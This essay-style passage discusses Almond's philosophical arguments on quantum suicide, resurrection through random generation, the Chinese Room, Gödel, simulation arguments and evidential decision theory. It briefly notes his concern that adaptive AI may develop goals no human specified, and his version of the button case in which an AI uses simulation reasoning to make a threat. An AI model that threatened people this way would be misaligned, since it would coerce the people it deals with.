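In *Civilization-Level Quantum Suicide* (2008), Almond applied the idea to whole civilizations. Turchin describes a civilization that stakes its existence on some outcome it needs, so that it survives only in the branches where that outcome occurs. Everyone shares the same fate, so nobody is left in a world without the others. Almond suggested that this might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. They would have disappeared from almost every branch, including ours.

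The gamble achieves nothing as a way of solving problems. A civilization that guesses a 100-bit code at random is right in about one branch in 10^30. Those branches would have existed anyway, and the gamble only destroys the rest. Almond's point about tricks also applies here, because any fault in the arrangement more likely than one in 10^30 would account for most of the survivors. Turchin has a similar worry, that a civilization with so little measure could end up in a simulation run by a hostile supercivilization.

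The idea explains the Fermi paradox only if nearly every civilization makes the same choice. Turchin thinks this unlikely because the risk is obvious, and even a few cautious civilizations would leave evidence throughout the sky.

### Bringing back the dead at random

Almond had used quantum branches in a gentler way in 2006, in *Many-Worlds Assisted Mind Uploading*, which he called a thought experiment. A technician who has lost the file containing someone's brain scan writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a quantum random generator. If many worlds is true, every possible sequence comes up in some branch, so in at least one of them the new file matches the lost one exactly.

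Turchin (2018) raises three objections in *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*. The first is that the recovered person has almost no measure, only one in 2^(10^15) for a scan of 10^15 bits. The second is that almost everyone else who runs the program gets something that isn't human and that may suffer or cause suffering. The third is that damaged versions of the person far outnumber the correct one, since a file of n bits has n neighbours that differ from it by a single bit. One wrong bit in 10^15 would hardly matter, but vastly more files have many errors than have just one.

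Turchin explains the proposed repairs using Bob, who wants to bring back his friend John Smith and cares only about the name. Picking the characters of the name at random mostly gives gibberish, and fewer than one copy in 10^30 is called John Smith. The first repair is to start from a general model of a human mind, so that any random settings produce a workable person. In the example, this gives Bob ordinary human names, and the share of John Smiths rises to about one in 10^10. The second repair is to put in everything known about the dead person and leave only the gaps to chance. Bob remembers that his friend was either John Smith or John Simpson, so he tosses a quantum coin, and John Smith comes back in half the branches.

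Turchin tries to recover the missing half by using other universes. Suppose two universes match exactly, except that Bob's friend was a Smith in one and a Simpson in the other. Both Bobs have the same memories, so both toss the coin, and each universe produces a Smith in half its branches. Together, these branches give John Smith as much measure as he had before he died. A particular Bob may get the other Bob's friend, but he can't tell the difference.

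The arithmetic works only if the generator produces people in the same proportions as they lived. If nine universes in ten had lost a Smith and one had lost a Simpson, a fair coin would bring back too few Smiths and too many Simpsons. With real minds, the proportions are much harder to get right. A commenter on Turchin's post pointed out that people's traits come from the lives they led, so choosing each setting separately at random would mostly produce people who could never have existed, with contradictory memories or skills they had never practised. Sampling properly would mean simulating whole human histories, which the commenter thought might take several billion stars a billion years. Turchin answered that each universe need only run one history that fits the known facts, with chance filling in the rest. That saves a lot of computing, but the commenter still doubted that the simulated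 lives would match the real ones closely enough, and would rather make new people, with a fraction of the computing, than try to bring back the dead.

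## Can machines think, and can a choice be evidence that you are simulated?

Almond's arguments about the coloured balls and the resurrected dead both depend on the assumption that a program can have a mind. He thought it could, and his shortest argument was that intelligent machines already exist, because humans are such machines. He told an interviewer that if matter can come together to form thinking humans, someone can repeat the process. He called the idea of an immaterial soul incoherent. He also rejected the different arguments that John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose make against thinking computers.

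In a 2009 interview with Almond, Searle agreed that some machines think, since brains are machines that think, and had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of another material. But he denied that running a program is ever enough for thinking. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits with a set of rules and a huge filing system of cards. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he moves cards as the rules direct, and he passes out answers so good that the room seems to have political views. Although he does everything a computer running the program would do, he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

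Almond first suggested that the understanding might belong to the whole system, since nobody expects a single neuron to understand anything. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the cards and work in an open field. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Almond replied that the man might now be running a second mind. If you asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would truthfully say no, but if you asked in Chinese, he would say yes. The two minds might vote for different parties. Searle called this a "desperate maneuver", because the supposed Chinese speaker also has only symbols to work with.

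Searle's answer assumes what it needs to prove. His critics suggested that following the rules produces somebody other than the man who understands Chinese, much as neurons that know no Chinese produce a Chinese speaker. There may be no such person, but the man's inability to work out the meanings from the rules isn't evidence either way. One can also accept only part of Searle's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

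Almond then gave an example that made him uncomfortable with his own side. Elizabeth, a computer scientist who believes that the right program is a mind, makes friends in a chat room with Alan, who describes himself as an AI on a university supercomputer. She visits and finds a student called Fred, who has been making Alan up for fun. "Alan" later writes to apologize and argues that Fred's brain has been running a real Alan all along, one who sincerely believed he was on a supercomputer and doesn't find the joke funny. Almond doubted that many people would stay friends with Alan, and Searle said that Alan doesn't exist.

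Searle is probably right about Alan, but this gives little support to his Chinese Room argument. Fred uses his own knowledge of English and of grief to decide what Alan would say, whereas the man in the room contributes no understanding. Almond's theory of measure can also explain the difference. Fred only has to invent a few sentences at a time, so an interpretation of his brain as containing a complete Alan would have to supply most of Alan itself.

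Almond told Searle that he did not exactly hold "Strong AI", Searle's name for the claim that computation alone is enough for a mind, because he thought the substrate mattered statistically. He also asked how Searle could know that other people's brains met the physical requirements for consciousness, when no two brains are identical. Searle answered that other humans and animals have the mechanisms that make him conscious, but later in the interview he admitted that nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness. Without knowing that, he can reasonably infer that other brains are probably conscious because they resemble his own, but he can't say which differences would prevent a machine from being conscious.

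### Penrose and Gödel

As Almond explained to Searle, Penrose thinks that brains depend on physics no computer can reproduce, so a simulated brain wouldn't behave correctly. Searle, by contrast, allows that the simulation could write poetry and beg you not to turn it off, and still have no mind. What machines can do is therefore evidence about Penrose's view but not about Searle's.

Part of the case for Penrose's view comes from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. He showed that for any consistent set of formal rules that can handle basic arithmetic, we can build a sentence that means, in effect, "these rules cannot prove this sentence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes the argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas based on this theorem in 1961. If the rules could prove the sentence, they would contradict themselves,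 so they can't prove it, which means it is true. A machine that produces theorems works like a set of formal rules, so it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. We can see that the sentence is true, so Lucas concluded that our minds are not such machines.

Almond wrote an essay called *A Refutation of Penrose's Godel-Turing Proof that Computational Artificial Intelligence is Impossible*. The usual objection to Lucas comes from Hilary Putnam, who made it before Lucas had published, as gjm remarked in steven0461's thread. A machine's Gödel sentence is true only if the machine's rules are consistent. The machine can prove as well as we can that if its rules are consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. To do better than the machine, we would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody can see that at a glance in a system as complicated as a human brain.

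### Is a simulation a real thing?

Searle told Almond that "simulation is not duplication". A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, and no one expects a simulated stomach to digest a pizza. Almond had a general answer to this in his LessWrong comments. He argued that no clear line separates simulations from real things, since both are arrangements of matter. Two real cats count as the same kind of thing because their arrangements share some property, and a simulation can also share properties with its original.

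Almond rejected the common argument that simulations can't be real because we can unplug them. A nuclear weapon breaks an ordinary place into smaller pieces and destroys its organization, and turning off a simulation likewise destroys its organization but leaves the computer behind. He also argued that being able to run something backwards doesn't show that it lacks other properties, such as a mind. We can rewind many simulations only because we build computers to be predictable and easy to change, and an analogue computer might never produce the same simulation twice.

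These are good replies to the arguments about unplugging and rewinding. But the argument about cats only shifts the disagreement to which shared property matters. A simulated calculator really does add, since adding only requires getting the right outputs from the right inputs, while digestion requires actual chemicals to break down actual food. The dispute is about whether thinking is more like adding or digesting. The LessWrong post *We are not living in a simulation* takes conscious experiences to be physical phenomena like gravity, and argues that reasoning about a physical phenomenon doesn't cause it, just as drawing a detailed map doesn't create land.

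The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more detailed case against conscious programs in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, because what neurons do can't be separated from their chemistry and the work of staying alive. If consciousness depends on this, copying the brain's computations onto a chip would leave out something essential. Seth doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but thinks it would probably require something much more like a living thing.

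Almond once told another commenter that a claim about consciousness depended on an assumption about how specific its substrate must be, and that this assumption was "far from obvious". He could fairly raise the same objection to Seth's view, but it also applies to his own theory, which lets the substrate change how likely you are to be a given mind but assumes that any substrate can support one. If Seth is right, a billion simulations with red balls would contain no conscious observers.

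### Designs for an artificial mind

Almond also tried to design a mind. The index on Reducing Suffering lists five essays on an approach he called "planning as modelling", including two new versions and one on the horizon problem. That problem arises when a program looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can miss a disaster one step later. The nineteen parts of *An Attempt to Generalize AI* begin with a system for modelling the world and continue with planning, forgetting, efficiency and relevance. Part 15 is called *A Complete Description*, and the series also includes essays on dreaming and autism. Engineers built today's leading AI systems differently, by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, then improving them with feedback and practice.

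Almond didn't think a designer needed to copy the brain's wiring. He expected the brain to be inefficient, because evolution works without foresight. He also objected to counting the DNA in every cell separately when working out how much information a brain contains. He said nobody would count the DNA once per cell if a central server held one copy and controlled all the cells remotely. He accepted, though, that an adult brain contains a lot of information that came from its surroundings.

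In 2009 an anonymous commenter in steven0461's thread asked Almond about Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI with goals that are safe for people. He answered that it was "possible and inevitable", though he was unsure when. He seems to have meant advanced AI in general, because he went straight to its risks. He thought some people understated these risks by comparing simple systems with ones that have minds. A system built to adapt to its environment might start with simple goals and develop more sophisticated ones to serve them, including goals that no human had specified. He thought the work would need "extreme caution", but that leaving it to dangerous people wouldn't make it safer. He ended by asking readers not to treat him as an authority on the subject.

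His point about goals doesn't depend on how anyone builds the system. His point about dangerous people is weaker, because careful developers can also speed up a race by joining it.

### Newcomb's boxes

If simulated people can be conscious, you might be one. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) answers common questions about an argument Bostrom first published in 2003. The argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become far more advanced, almost no civilizations that become that advanced run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Suppose one civilization in a thousand becomes that advanced and runs a million simulated histories, each with as many people as a real one. There would then be a thousand simulated histories for every real one, so your chance of being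 in a real one would be about one in a thousand.

One question in the FAQ is whether anyone could compute an entire universe. In another discussion, Almond denied that very large computers would have to collapse into black holes. He imagined a huge sphere with circular tunnels inside it, where magnets hold moving projectiles away from the walls. Projectiles moving much faster than orbital speed would push outwards and help hold the structure up.

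Bostrom's argument is about how many simulated people there are. Almond asked whether your own choice could be evidence that you are one of them. For that he needed evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever act would be the best news. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. The two usually agree, but they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A predictor shows you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You can take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

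To find the evidential value of an act, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act, and add up the results. If the predictor is right 99% of the time:

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A causal theorist takes both boxes anyway. The money is already there or it isn't, and taking both gets you $1,000 more in either case. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the evidential rule with never telling you to pick the less desirable of two acts, whereas causal theorists have to allow that a rational person sometimes should.

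Almond thought the predictor didn't need to be all-knowing. It could know everything except its own future behaviour, and so know only what you would do for each way it might behave. If it was going to talk to you before you chose, it would have to decide what to say in order to predict your choice, and so it would be deciding between outcomes.

A standard objection to the evidential rule is the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence that you will get cancer, but giving it up won't prevent the cancer. Almond said that someone whom the lesion absolutely compels to smoke might still spend days deliberating, even though the result was inevitable all along. If the laws of physics determine everything, he added, you could say the same of any decision. He gave a similar answer about a being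 that controls your brain by making you think certain thoughts. If being caused to think them makes you irrational, then you are also irrational when physics causes your thoughts.

This makes the person with the lesion look like an ordinary decision-maker, but it doesn't explain why they should give up a harmless pleasure. Defenders of the evidential rule usually say that the person can already feel the urge to smoke, which is evidence about the lesion, so smoking provides no further evidence.

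Determinism also produces some of the best cases against causal decision theory. The philosopher Arif Ahmed imagines two bets on the claim that the past has already determined that you will take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 leaves you better off either way, and you can't change the past, so a causal theorist seems committed to taking it. But if determinism is true, anyone who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose $1, and anyone who takes Bet 2 is certain to win $1. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* concludes that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory, that Ahmed's examples support the evidential one, and that a new account is needed to get both right.

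### The button

In Almond's own case, you have made a computer that can simulate a huge number of conscious beings, and you have to decide whether to start it by pressing a button. Everyone it simulates will face the same choice, with a computer and a button of their own. Almond connected the case to "choosing" whether you are in a simulation, with the word in quotation marks. One of his essays has the title *Can you retroactively put yourself in a computer simulation?*

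Suppose the machine simulates a million people, and everyone thinks so much alike that they all make the same choice as the machine's builder. If you press the button, so did the builder, and you are one of 1,000,001 people who pressed it, with only about one chance in a million of being the builder. If you don't press it, neither did the builder, so no simulations exist and you must be the builder. Your choice therefore seems to show whether you were already simulated when you made it.

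People needn't agree this closely. Suppose that the builder and all the simulated people decide independently, each with an even chance of pressing. If you press, the builder must have pressed, because you are either the builder or a simulated person who exists only because the builder pressed. About 500,000 simulated people also press, so your chance of being the builder is about one in 500,000. If you refuse, either the builder refused and you are the only person there, or the builder pressed and you are one of about 500,000 simulated people who refused. If you treat yourself as a random pick from whoever exists, your chance of being the builder after refusing is about two in three.

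That result depends on how you make the random pick. One reply to the cryonics argument was to give more weight to possibilities that contain more observers. If you do that here, your chance of being the builder is about one in 500,000 whether or not you press, so your choice is not evidence that you are simulated. It is still evidence if everyone chooses alike, because then no simulated person can refuse. Under Almond's theory of measure, if it took 20 more bits to find each simulated mind than to find the builder's, the million simulated people would together have about as much measure as the builder. If everyone chose alike, pressing would then leave you with roughly even odds of being simulated.

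Suppose that simulated people will get an afterlife worth 100 points, and that whoever presses the button loses one point. When everyone chooses alike, the evidential rule gives pressing an expected value of about 99 and refusing a value of zero. The causal theorist replies that pressing doesn't change whether you are simulated. If you are the builder, you lose a point and remain in the real world, and if you are simulated, you lose a point when you would have got the afterlife anyway.

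This reply is more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where nearly everyone who takes only the closed box ends up rich. Nearly everyone who presses the button also does well, but the builder, whose button creates all the people who do well, never does. Someone who knows they are the builder has no selfish reason to press it. The evidential argument works only for someone who doesn't know whether they are the builder and can't find out before choosing. Almond offered the argument only for discussion and said he was sure people could object to it. He also described a version in which an AI uses the same reasoning to make a threat.

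### From simulations to distant civilizations

Almond defended the evidential approach at greater length in a two-part 2010 series, *On Causation and Correlation*. The title of Part 1 states that evidential decision theory is correct, and Part 2 covers its implications. On LessWrong, he said the series supported the approach "with some fairly major qualifications", so the title of Part 1 sounds more confident than he was.

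He had already suggested one possible implication in his comments, which was that if you behave ethically in a simulation, the people running it may be more likely to treat you well "in return". He admitted that this was a strange use of the phrase, because your behaviour needn't influence theirs. He compared the idea to the view that people facing Newcomb's problem should act as if they influence others whose behaviour is related to their own.

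Later researchers applied this kind of reasoning to distant civilizations. Staff at the Foundational Research Institute, which worked on preventing suffering on a vast scale, cited Part 2 in a talk. Caspar Oesterheld argued in detail for cooperating with such civilizations in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If the universe is large enough, it probably contains beings who reason about decisions as we do but want different things. We can't affect them or hear from them, but if we decide to give some weight to what they want, that is evidence that they do the same for us, and everyone may do better as a result.

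Suppose two civilizations can never make contact. Each can act selfishly and produce 10 units of what it values, or compromise and produce 7 units of what it values and 7 of what the other values. A causal theorist acts selfishly, since 10 is more than 7 and its choice can't affect the other civilization's. But if both are sure to choose alike, compromising gives each 14 units and selfishness only 10.

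Nobody here has to wonder whether they are simulated, so the argument avoids the main weakness of the button case. But it requires a strong connection between the choices. In this example, the other civilization has to be at least 43 percentage points more likely to compromise if you compromise than if you act selfishly. Two civilizations that have never exchanged a signal would need to reason in very similar ways for the difference to be that large, and neither can check whether the other does.
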